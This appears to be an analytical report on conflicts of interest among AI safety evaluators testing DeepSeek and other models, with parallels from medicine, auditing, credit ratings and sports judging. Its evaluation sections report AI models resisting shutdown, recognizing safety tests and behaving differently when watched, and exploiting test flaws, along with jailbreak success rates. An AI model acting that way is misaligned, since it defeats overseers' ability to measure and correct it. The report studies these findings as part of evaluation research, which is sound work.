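FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, tested V4 Pro's safeguards in May 2026. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model blocked every harmful request made directly. Jailbreaks that took little skill succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every area tested, and the jailbroken model was nearly as good at biology, chemistry and coding as before. FAR.AI sells no competing model, but an alarming result draws attention to its cause.

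An evaluator with no product to sell can still be careless. EuroSafeAI's *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* (2026), from a group in Zurich, gives DeepSeek V4 Flash an overall grade of D, "Poor," beside a score of "NaN / 100." NaN stands for "not a number," which software displays when a calculation has failed. One of the component grades reads "Dundefined." These errors make the overall grade unreliable.

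Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, found that AI models can recognize when they are being tested, which is a problem for every evaluator. It used a test that Anthropic first developed to place Chinese models in fictional situations that threatened their goals or continued operation. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 recognized the test 60% of the time, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%, according to a summary by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a rate of nearly 80% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Neo's researchers attributed DeepSeek's low rate to weaker reasoning, not better behaviour.

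A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in normal use. Fangcun and Concordia both found frequent signs of test recognition in DeepSeek's later models and urged caution about their own results. Fangcun's model also tended to mistake real tasks for tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Chinese models also adjust their behaviour. Recognition rates alone cannot establish this, because a model could notice a test and still behave the same way.

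The ranking of models depends on how one measures recognition. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* examined 2,544 records of Kimi K3 at work and found that it referred to the evaluation set-up in about 61% of them, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5. In Neo's test, a Claude model was well ahead of a Kimi model. But the two studies used different versions of both models, and LatchBio counted mentions of things like a grader during a task, while Neo counted recognition that a threat was fictional.

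### What remains after matching the tests

The table compares tests of DeepSeek's models. In one of them, SPLX, a security company, tested V3.1 without a protective prompt and then with one of its own.

| Evaluator | Interest | DeepSeek version | Property tested | Result | Available data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sells competing models | R1-0528 | Refusal of 24 biological weapons questions | Refused 4 | Totals only |
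| Cisco | Sells AI protection | R1 | Resistance to jailbreaks | Complied with 50 of 50 | Public questions, attack details withheld |
| DeepSeek | Developer | R1 | Resistance to jailbreaks | 85.9% unsafe, or 4.3% with its filter | Rates in a journal article |
| CAISI, via NIST | Part of a rival government | R1-0528 | Resistance to a common jailbreak | Complied with 94% | Public jailbreaks, some private tests |
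| SPLX's *Deepseek-V3.1 AI Red Teaming* (2025) | Sells AI protection | V3.1 | Safety score | 12.26%, or 98.53% with its own prompt | Summary scores |
| CAISI | Part of a rival government | V4 Pro, April | General ability | About 8 months behind | Scores, with some private tests |
| UK AISI | Allied government, needs US developers' cooperation | V4 Pro, April | Hacking ability | 5 months behind on short tasks, further on long ones | Average scores and task descriptions |
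| Struppek and colleagues | Nonprofit, campaigns on AI risk | V4 Pro, April | Refusals | Blocked 100% of plain requests, almost none with jailbreaks | Rates for each attack |
| Neo Research, via MEXC | Specializes in safety tests | V4 Pro | Recognition of tests | 17% | Rates for each model |
| EuroSafeAI | Academic nonprofit | V4 Flash | Human rights and political harm | D and A | One-page certificate |
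| Fangcun AI, via AsiaOne | Chinese group, no DeepSeek money | V4.1 Flash-1017 | Resistance to shutdown | 39%, or 2% when told to allow it | Long public report |
| Concordia AI | Paid by DeepSeek | V4 Pro 0813 | Resistance to shutdown | 40%, or 12% with guardrails | Public report |

Several of the apparent disagreements arise because evaluators measured different properties or used different set-ups. FAR.AI's results could support a headline calling V4 Pro safe or one calling it defenceless, depending on whether the writer chose the results for plain requests or for jailbreaks. SPLX's result for the same model went from 12% to nearly 99% when it added a prompt, a larger change than most of the differences between evaluators. Anthropic told Congress that R1 posed no materially new risk, while Cisco reported that R1 had failed completely. Both can be true because Anthropic was describing the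 model's capability and Cisco was describing its safeguards.

EuroSafeAI's grade of A for political harm, which covers resistance to propaganda, may not contradict CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models repeat Communist Party narratives. CAISI tested older models and measured whether their answers agreed with particular claims. A model could refuse to write propaganda for a user and still give a misleading answer about Taiwan.

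A rival government, a security company and DeepSeek itself all found that jailbreaks usually worked on R1 when no extra filter was running, and their results were close. Their interests differ enough that bias is a poor explanation for the agreement. Fangcun and Concordia reported similar shutdown figures, 39% and 40%, but these are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear because the groups tested different models. One figure also fell sharply with an explicit instruction, and the other with guardrails.

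Two disagreements would probably remain even if the tests were better matched. The first is about how well DeepSeek's protections work for people who use its own service, which is unclear. DeepSeek reported that its filter stopped most jailbreaks of R1, while FAR.AI's jailbreaks of V4 Pro nearly always worked through DeepSeek's official interface for developers. The filter may not run there, or it may not have stopped these attacks. The second disagreement is about values. If a model declines to criticize China's leaders, the two governments would agree about what it did but not about whether it was a fault, so the model could do well on a Chinese test of compliance with domestic law and badly on an American test of censorship.

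### When evaluators share a method

Agreement is weaker evidence when evaluators can make the same mistake. Suppose a reader again starts with a 20% estimate that a model is dangerous, and two evaluators, each as accurate as the disinterested one from earlier, both call it dangerous.

| Relation between their errors | Probability of danger |
|---|---|
| Independent | 95% |
| Half of each evaluator's errors come from a shared flaw | 80% |
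| All errors shared | 69% |

The last figure is what one evaluator would have achieved alone.

Evaluators of Chinese models share some tests and software. Neo used a test from Anthropic, which competes with the companies whose models Neo was testing. Concordia ran a benchmark with the same name as Anthropic's test, Agentic-Misalignment, and found that DeepSeek's model often recognized it as a test. If this makes the model behave better, laboratories in Singapore and Beijing could both underestimate the danger, whatever they hoped to find. CAISI ran its agent tests of V4 Pro with Inspect, UK AISI's free software, so a fault in Inspect could affect results in both the US and the UK.

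Evaluators who share a grading model can also agree on a wrong result. The automated grader in OpenAI's test misjudged Claude, making it appear easier to jailbreak than it was. Ten evaluators using that grader would all have reached the same wrong conclusion.

Sharing tests and tools also has advantages, because common tests make results comparable, and when many people use a free tool, they find more of its faults. An evaluator can keep most of these benefits by running the common test and then adding its own questions, with a different grader and some human checks.

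Shared funders are harder to correct for, because they affect which questions evaluators ask. If one donor worried about biological weapons pays for four charities' tests, all four may use sound, separate methods and still not test for fraud or surveillance. Their agreement would be good evidence about biological weapons, but readers could easily mistake the lack of findings about other risks for evidence that those risks are low.

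## Evidence from other fields on interested judges

It is hard to measure how much the interests of AI evaluators affect their results, because evaluators seldom test the same version of a model for the same property, and nobody knows the right answer in advance. Researchers in other fields have had better opportunities to measure this effect. Some have compared trials that different companies ran on the same two drugs. Others have repeated an auditor's pollution readings a few days later, or compared the scores that several judges gave the same ski jump.

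### Drug companies testing their competitors' drugs

A company that tests its own drug against a competitor's is in much the same position as Anthropic when it tested DeepSeek's model beside Claude. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) reviewed trials that compared the newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. Two physicians, who did not know the sponsors, read the abstracts of 30 company-sponsored trials with the drugs' names and doses hidden and judged which drug had done better. They agreed every time, and in 27 of the 30 abstracts the winner was the sponsor's drug. Peer review did not seem to help, since the sponsor's drug won in 19 of the 21 peer-reviewed abstracts. When different companies tested the same pair of drugs, they tended to reach opposite conclusions.

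Companies may run more trials when they expect to win, so bias may not explain all of the 90% figure. But suppose the sponsor's drug was better in half of the trials, as it would be if both makers in each pair ran the same number. In 100 such trials, the sponsor's drug would win 90 times, and at least 40 of those wins would be wrong. A win would therefore raise the chance that the sponsor's drug is better from 50% to at most 56%. A loss, like other statements against interest, would be much stronger evidence.

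Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) did a larger review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, for Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. It combined papers that had compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

| Finding | Frequency in sponsored studies relative to others | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product worked | 1.27 times | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
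| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 times | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 times | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusion agreed with the results | 0.83 times | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If half of independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored studies would. This is a moderate bias, and the evidence on harms is too limited to show one. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment), so a reader who used a quality checklist to screen out biased studies would have kept them.

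The last row of the table suggests that readers should trust a sponsor's data more than its summary. Hansen, Lundh and colleagues (2019) give similar advice in *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews*. They were uncertain whether authors' financial conflicts are associated with the results of reviews that pool other people's studies, but they recommend reading the conclusions of such reviews with skepticism. Cisco's report on R1 fits this pattern because Llama's poor result appears only in a chart.

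### How honest data can favour a sponsor

Heres and colleagues also read the full reports to find out why trials kept favoring the sponsors' drugs, and dose was one likely reason. By the mid-1990s, several studies had found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, and that higher doses caused more movement problems without working any better. Some trials still allowed up to 12 milligrams, while risperidone's own manufacturer used 2 to 6 milligrams in some of its trials. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 milligrams, below its most effective dose of 20.

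In AI testing, the equivalent of a drug's dose is how an evaluator sets up a model, including its instructions, tools and budget. Heres and colleagues suggest asking the competitor to propose the dose of its own drug, since it knows the drug best. CAISI did something similar when it used the maths prompt that Z.ai recommends for GLM-5.2.

Other choices have equivalents too:

| Choice | In the drug trials | In AI testing |
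|---|---|---|
| Whom or what to test | Patients who may already have failed to respond to the older drug | Attacks that testers collected because they had already worked on one of the models |
| Passing mark | A drug counted as "no worse" if it had just over 60% of its competitor's effect | A developer calls its safeguards "comparable" with a competitor's |
| Outcome | Weight gain, when one drug was already known to cause it | Refusals, when one model tends to give harmless answers instead of refusing |
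| Repeated analysis | Many tests of memory and thinking, with no correction for their number | Many benchmarks or prompts, with the largest effect in the headline |
| Reporting | Good results in detail, bad ones in a sentence at the end | One model named in the text, the rest left to a chart |

OpenAI's tests of Claude had the first of these problems, but it put OpenAI at a disadvantage. OpenAI reused attacks that had misled its own models, much as if a drug company had recruited trial patients for whom its drug had already failed. DeepSeek applied a lenient standard when it called R1's safety comparable to GPT-4o's despite the large gap on jailbreaks.

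Companies also presented one trial at several conferences under different lead authors, which could make it look like several independent studies. News coverage can do the same with AI tests. Fortune, Gizmodo and SecurityWeek all reported Cisco's 100% figure, which came from one test of 50 requests.

Heres and colleagues could not prove that any of these choices had changed a result. They thought most of the problems were subtle and did not accuse the companies of intending to mislead. The sponsored trials often had better methods than the independent ones, some of which had as few as nine patients in a group. Independent trials can also be criticized over dose. CATIE, a large antipsychotic trial funded by the US government, found olanzapine relatively effective, but critics objected that patients had received a higher dose of it than of its competitors. *CATIE's surprises*, in MDedge, calculates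 that the average dose of ziprasidone, one of those competitors, was 30% below the equivalent of olanzapine's.

Trials run by interested parties can still be useful when combined. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants and found olanzapine more effective than risperidone, and risperidone more effective than quetiapine. These results rank the drugs, whereas the title of the 2006 paper has them beating each other in a circle. Pooling works best when companies with opposite interests have all published trials, because their biases partly cancel. If a developer publishes nothing about its model's dangers, it provides no findings to offset the biases in its competitors' tests.

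The exact percentages from medicine do not apply to AI. Drug companies need a new group of patients for every trial, while an AI evaluator can repeat the same questions on the same open-weight model as often as it likes. A doubtful AI result is therefore much easier to check if the tester publishes the questions and settings. But drug companies work under medical regulators and increasingly register their trials in advance, so a missing trial result is easier to notice than an AI test that a security company abandoned.

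### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An evaluator that a developer hires faces pressure to be lenient. The strongest evidence on this problem is a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had been required to hire an auditor each year to measure what they released into the air and water. The regulator could strip auditors of their certification for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

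The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, which covered the cost of the work and a modest profit.
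3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within about ten days. These colleges audited a different class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors they were checking.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

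Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then measure dishonesty fairly directly under both systems.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
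| Colleges' soot and dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range that shows compliance without attracting attention. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, but 59% of the colleges' readings were over it. The new system removed most of the false reports, but the gap between 39% and 14% shows that some remained.

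Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. This suggests that the auditors' incentives mattered more than their characters. When the researchers compared these firms' readings with the colleges', the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant.

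The experiment cannot show which of the four parts caused the results, because the researchers introduced the first three together. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. But every auditor in the new system started receiving it at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without random assignment, for instance, an auditor known for leniency would still win business, and without repeat readings a plant could quietly pay its auditor for a better report.

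Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, or 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The reduction was mostly in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Accurate reports probably changed behaviour most at the dirtiest plants because those plants had more reason to fear the consequences. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over.

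### What Gujarat can teach about AI testing

DeepSeek's contract with Concordia set a fixed fee, as the new system did, but DeepSeek still chose the evaluator, and neither organization has described any repeat testing by a third party. If Duflo and colleagues are right that the new system's parts depend on each other, the fixed fee is only modest reassurance.

The biggest difference is that Gujarat's regulator had the authority to order a plant to submit an audit and to close it for refusing. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the plants that later submitted audits had lost their water or electricity at least once for breaking the rules. The American government cannot make a company in Beijing accept an auditor the company did not choose, and even in the United States, CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. A government also cannot easily threaten a foreign developer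 with the penalties that persuaded the dirtiest plants to clean up.

Repeat measurement transfers better to AI, at least for open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can refuse access or change the model between tests. Repeat tests are also less informative for AI than for pollution. When two laboratories agree on how much soot a chimney emits, regulators can compare the figure with a legal limit. Two evaluators could agree exactly on how often a model answers questions about pathogens and still not know how much it would help someone make a weapon.

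The auditors in the Gujarat experiment were lenient towards the clients who paid them, so it is weak evidence about testers like Cisco, whose customers are the businesses that use a model.

### Who pays for bond ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors once paid for the ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and its competitor S&P did the same in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

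When only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging them too, S&P's ratings rose to the same level. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, according to the three researchers' 2011 summary, and saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, such as on bonds likely to bring high fees.

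*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) disputes the conclusion that the higher ratings were biased. It reports that once issuers were paying, agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that investors paid. On this account, ratings rose because the agencies were better informed. This explanation is hard to separate from bias, because S&P raised ratings only on bonds with more at stake, including those of weaker companies, and an issuer's private information could matter most for those bonds.

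The same uncertainty applies to AI evaluators. A developer that hires an evaluator can give it unreleased versions, internal test results and access to engineers who answer questions. A favourable report could reflect that extra knowledge, the fee, or both. Readers could tell these explanations apart more easily if they could check ratings of AI models against an outcome as clear as a default, but a dangerous model might go years without causing a disaster.

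Making the users pay would not remove the conflict. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that ratings can favour the positions of the investors who pay for them. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. By analogy, customers who can check a security company's methods may curb its tendency to exaggerate threats.

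Ownership can also affect an evaluator's ratings. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015), a working paper, covers 2001 to 2010, when two shareholders together held about 23.5% of the agency. Compared with S&P, Moody's gave more favourable ratings to companies in which those shareholders had important investments, and the gap grew with the size and length of the investment. This finding is relevant to Meta's stake in Scale AI, but Kedia and colleagues could compare Moody's ratings with S&P's, whereas outsiders have no equivalent benchmark for Scale's rankings.

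### Judges and their compatriots

No experiment has measured how patriotism affects government tests of AI, but sport offers thousands of decisions by judges whose nationality is known. Zitzewitz (2006) found in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* that judges scored their compatriots higher than other judges did. The size of the bias seemed to vary with the stakes, the scrutiny and how subjective the task was.

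*Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (Zitzewitz, 2012) reports that figure skating judges scored skaters from their own country 0.45 standard deviations higher than other judges did. Here, the standard deviation measures how much judges disagree about the same performance. If their scores follow a bell curve, a typical score from a compatriot judge would be higher than about two-thirds of the other judges' scores.

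Zitzewitz (2014), in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, explains that when a ski jumper had a compatriot on the panel, the other four judges slightly lowered their scores for that athlete, which cancelled the advantage from the compatriot's favoritism. In figure skating, the other judges raised their scores, probably because judges were trading votes, and most of the skater's benefit came from these other judges. Ski jumping's international federation also picked the least biased judges for events like the Olympics, while skating's national federations picked the most biased.

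A later study confirmed only part of this. *Ski Jumping Judging Bias* (2022) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Krumer and colleagues on some 15,000 jumps between 2010 and 2017. They found that judges favoured compatriots, especially judges from more corrupt countries, but found no sign that the other judges adjusted their scores in response. Science Norway mentions a bias of 0.22 points for one country, compared with a usual spread of 0.3 in the scores for a jump. Favouritism is therefore well supported, but there isn't good evidence that fair-minded colleagues will correct it.

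Government evaluators of AI more often judge a competitor's model than praise their own country's, so sports judges' bias against foreigners is a closer parallel than their favouritism towards compatriots. Braeunig (2025), in *National bias in international sports judging*, notes that researchers have studied bias against foreigners much less than favouritism. UC Davis' *Politics Bias Olympic Figure Skating Scores* describes how Cold War judges from NATO or the Warsaw Pact tended to mark down skaters from the opposing alliance. If AI evaluators behave similarly, a British signature on an American report about a Chinese model is a weaker check than a signature from a country outside the rivalry.

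The findings about who picks the judges also seem relevant to CAISI, whose leaders answer to politicians with a stake in the results. But CAISI has more room for bias than a skating judge, because it decides which models to test and builds some of the tests, while sports judges all score the same performance on a common scale. It has less room for bias when it scores answers, because many of its benchmark questions have correct answers. If Zitzewitz's finding about subjective tasks carries over, bias is more likely in CAISI's choice of what to test and the wording of its announcements than in its scores.

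### Secrecy and extreme scores

After vote-trading scandals at the 1998 and 2002 Olympics, figure skating's governing body stopped revealing which judge had given which score, arguing that judges could then break corrupt deals in secret. Zitzewitz found that the total advantage of having a compatriot on the panel grew by about 20% afterwards. The increase was not statistically significant, but there was no sign of the hoped-for fall. The sport resumed identifying each judge's scores from the 2016–17 season, and BuzzFeed News' *The Edge* found that judges still gave skaters from their own country an average advantage of 3.4 points. Openness evidently does not end favouritism, but it lets outsiders measure it, which they cannot do under the US government's secret AI testing framework.

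A different reform worked better. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, studied 29,383 scores in freeski halfpipe, in which skiers perform tricks in a long channel of snow. Until the 2018–19 season, the result was the average of five judges' scores out of 100. The sport then moved to six or seven judges and began dropping the highest and lowest scores.

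Suppose five judges score a run 90, 90, 91, 91 and 92. A sixth thinks it deserves 91 but gives it 99 because the competitor is a compatriot. The exaggeration raises a plain average by 1.33 points, but it raises the average by only 0.25 if the highest and lowest scores are removed.

The change seems to have affected how judges scored, as well as how the final score was calculated. Before it, judges gave compatriots 0.43 points more than their colleagues did in men's events and 0.58 more in women's. Afterwards the gaps were −0.10 and 0.21, and in most analyses the remaining bias was not statistically significant. Judges may have become less biased because they disliked seeing their scores publicly crossed out. A season later, the sport also introduced an automatic alert for unusually large gaps between scores. This could have contributed, although judges' scores for the same run did not become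 more alike.

Trimming would be hard to apply to AI, because it needs several evaluators who measure the same thing on the same model. It also protects only against a biased minority. If a rival developer, two security companies and a competing government all publish exaggerated warnings about a model, dropping the most alarming one still leaves three exaggerated warnings. Zitzewitz makes a similar point about figure skating's older system, which used the median and may have encouraged a majority of judges to collude.

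## What an independent evaluator would need

Most existing rules on outside evaluators are meant to stop a developer from buying a good result. An independent evaluator of an undisclosed frontier model would also need protection from competitors, governments and sellers of security products.

### Eight requirements

| Requirement | Failure it prevents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No stake in the tested company or its competitors | A verdict that suits the evaluator's own finances | Meta owns nearly half of Scale AI, which ranks Meta's models |
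| Funding that the developer cannot withdraw | Leniency for fear of losing a client | Plants in Gujarat paid their own auditors, who often reported false passes |
| Appointment by someone other than the developer | Shopping for a lenient evaluator | DeepSeek chose Concordia AI to assess V4 Pro |
| Freedom to choose the tests | Tests that avoid awkward subjects | CAISI's instructions mention foreign influence but not American bias |
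| A right to publish | Unwelcome findings that never appear | Officials reportedly told CAISI to pause public reports |
| Tests and models fixed in advance | Picking the most striking result afterwards | CrowdStrike publicized the largest effect among 121 combinations of phrases |
| Equal treatment of domestic and foreign models | A common weakness that looks like one country's fault | CAISI's published evaluations are all of Chinese models |
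| A second body that checks hazardous results in private | Mistakes or exaggeration that nobody can detect | Only Anthropic has seen its 24 questions about biological weapons |

Evaluators could still have a stake in the results even if they were banned from owning shares in the company they test. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that some evaluators will come from AI companies and usually have to wait before they can sell their old employer's shares. Others may hope to work later for a company they have tested. A rule on shareholdings has to cover the whole industry, because someone who holds Anthropic shares has a reason to be harsh on DeepSeek as well as lenient on Anthropic.

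An evaluator can choose its tests freely and still commit to them before it sees any results. If the questions are too dangerous to publish, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the file containing them, which is a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one word produces a different string, so a second body that later receives the file can confirm that the questions haven't changed. If something unexpected turns up during testing, the evaluator should still pursue it and label the result as unplanned.

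The plan also has to cover test settings, such as the token budget. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), UK AISI found that models did up to 59% better on simulated network attacks when it raised their budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. An evaluator that could pick the budget after seeing both results could make the same model look weak or strong.

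Equal treatment requires testing American and Chinese models under the same conditions, as well as on the same questions. In CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, for example, only the American models had filters. Where possible, an evaluator could report every model's results with and without filters, so that readers could distinguish the model's own behavior from the effect of the filters.

The second body would need the questions, the answers and the grading rules, but it could publish only a single sentence saying whether it agreed. For example, a national laboratory could check whether R1-0528's answers to Anthropic's 24 questions would have worked. The second body's agreement would be much weaker evidence if it were accountable to the same politicians or donors as the first.

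### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI defines an "independent external" evaluator as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory" (the developer that signed the code) or its affiliates. The evaluator must also be "free from the Signatory's control in reaching conclusions and/or making recommendations," which contracts and conflict-of-interest policies help ensure.

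The definition covers only the evaluator's relationship with the developer. Read literally, it would make Anthropic an independent evaluator of DeepSeek, because Anthropic does not depend on DeepSeek. A conflict-of-interest policy might exclude a competitor, but the definition mentions such policies as a way to free the evaluator from the developer's control.

Developers appoint the evaluators themselves and must give them adequate time, computing power and access, including, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It also forbids developers to store or analyse evaluators' test runs without permission, which helps keep test questions confidential. One way to show that a result is reproducible is to give the test data and code securely to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator,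 which is close to having a second body check the result privately.

A developer can skip the outside evaluation if it fails to appoint a qualified evaluator after advertising for one, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The European think tank interface recommended a similar exemption for developers that search for four weeks without success. It also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, which would give someone other than the developer a say in who qualifies.

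The other exemption is for a model that is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model." The reference can be one of the developer's own models from before the code was published in July 2025, provided the developer has no good reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable. Outsiders don't need to have tested it. Today's leading models are far more capable than those of mid-2025, so this exemption is mostly useful for smaller models.

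### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Advocates had wanted the same rule in California and New York, but neither state's final law included it, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains. The audits begin in 2028, which leaves time to train auditors.

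The law firm DLA Piper (2026) quotes the central clause, which requires a large developer to retain "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the law's section on safety frameworks. The word "independent" describes the audit, and the developer picks the auditor. The duty applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, so it would not apply to a small company with a powerful model. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation, about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered, and $3 million for later violations.

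The audit checks compliance, so a developer could pass it with a badly chosen threshold. An auditor of xAI, for example, would have had to report that Grok 4 met the company's rule on lying. Still, an auditor could establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, which outsiders cannot see. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists requirements on auditors' access and on publishing the results, so the public should learn at least part of what auditors find.

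### How developers describe independence

A report on outside assessments from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, uses the word "independence" without formally defining it. The report lists "independence of judgment" among the features of a good assessment and recommends "methodological independence," which lets assessors approach a model "with a fresh perspective." The forum also accepts "internal assessors who are sufficiently independent" of the teams whose work they check.

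Independence of method helps catch honest mistakes. A tester with different methods may notice that a biology exam measures only textbook knowledge, or that a grader misreads polite refusals. It does much less to prevent concealment, because even an employee with excellent methods cannot publish a damaging result if the employer objects.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also emphasizes method, describing independent evaluations as ones where "outside teams apply their own methods." OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and promises that no payment depends on the results, as DeepSeek did with Concordia.

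OpenAI's terms on publication are more restrictive. It reviews and approves assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and a sample contract requires them to submit their work "for review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure." The same contract counts the assessor's work as OpenAI's confidential information. Another excerpt allows researchers to publish non-commercial findings about versions that are already public, so the restrictions are tightest before launch, when a warning would be most useful.

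A developer needs a chance to correct errors, but it could have that without approval power. For example, the evaluator could be required to wait two weeks for the developer's comments and publish them beside its own findings. Details that might help an attacker could go to the second body.

OpenAI's 2026 playbook is meant to inform national and international standards for evaluation. Its glossary of 21 terms does not define independence. The playbook recommends that evaluators disclose what claim they were testing, which version of the model they used, how much computing they allowed, and how they looked for cheating or refusals. Readers can use these details to detect a biased evaluator even if they don't know who paid for the work.

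In one of OpenAI's examples, a single judgment roughly halved the estimate of what a model could do. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Readers need both figures and the reason for the difference, because a rival could have published only the higher one to cause alarm and a friend of the developer might have published only the lower one.

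The playbook also asks outside testers of OpenAI's models to run at least a baseline through Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. This is reasonable, since a developer is likely to know how to get good performance from its own models. OpenAI also suggests that Codex could serve as the shared set-up for comparing different developers' models, but this is less neutral because OpenAI's models probably work best with it.

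### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. Their precedent is Germany's TÜVs, organizations that now certify cars and medical devices. The first TÜV began as an inspection association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865.

Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund run by an independent nonprofit. At 2025 spending levels, that came to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. Five companies would raise $50 million to $250 million, compared with $10 million a year for CAISI and about $80 million for UK AISI. The nonprofit would rotate evaluators after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie want the fund to "clearly define what it takes to qualify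 as an independent assessor," but they do not offer a definition themselves.

The fund would make an evaluator less dependent on the company it evaluates, but not fully independent. A contributor that disliked its evaluation results could leave unless a law or a long contract prevented it. If one of five equal contributors left, the fund would lose a fifth of its income, which is much easier to survive than losing an only client.

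The fund has a different problem with undisclosed frontier models. If American companies contributed and DeepSeek did not, DeepSeek's competitors would be paying for its evaluation. The nonprofit could reduce this conflict of interest by running the same tests on the contributors' own models and publishing all the results together.

| Text | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What the public sees |
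|---|---|---|---|
| EU *Code of Practice* | Developer | Developer supplies time, computing and other resources | A summary of the developer's own report, where necessary |
| Illinois law | Developer | Presumably the developer | Audit results, under rules set by the law |
| Frontier Model Forum | Developer | Left for future work | Left for future work |
| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI, unless the assessor declines | What OpenAI approves, for unreleased models |
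| Koivula and Tlaie | The fund | Companies and philanthropists, through the fund | Left to future standards |

### METR at Anthropic

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still depend on it for access. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR staff access much like that of its own employees. Six METR staff received company hardware and desks, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes independence much as the EU does. It says evaluators "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating," or depend on it financially or operationally.

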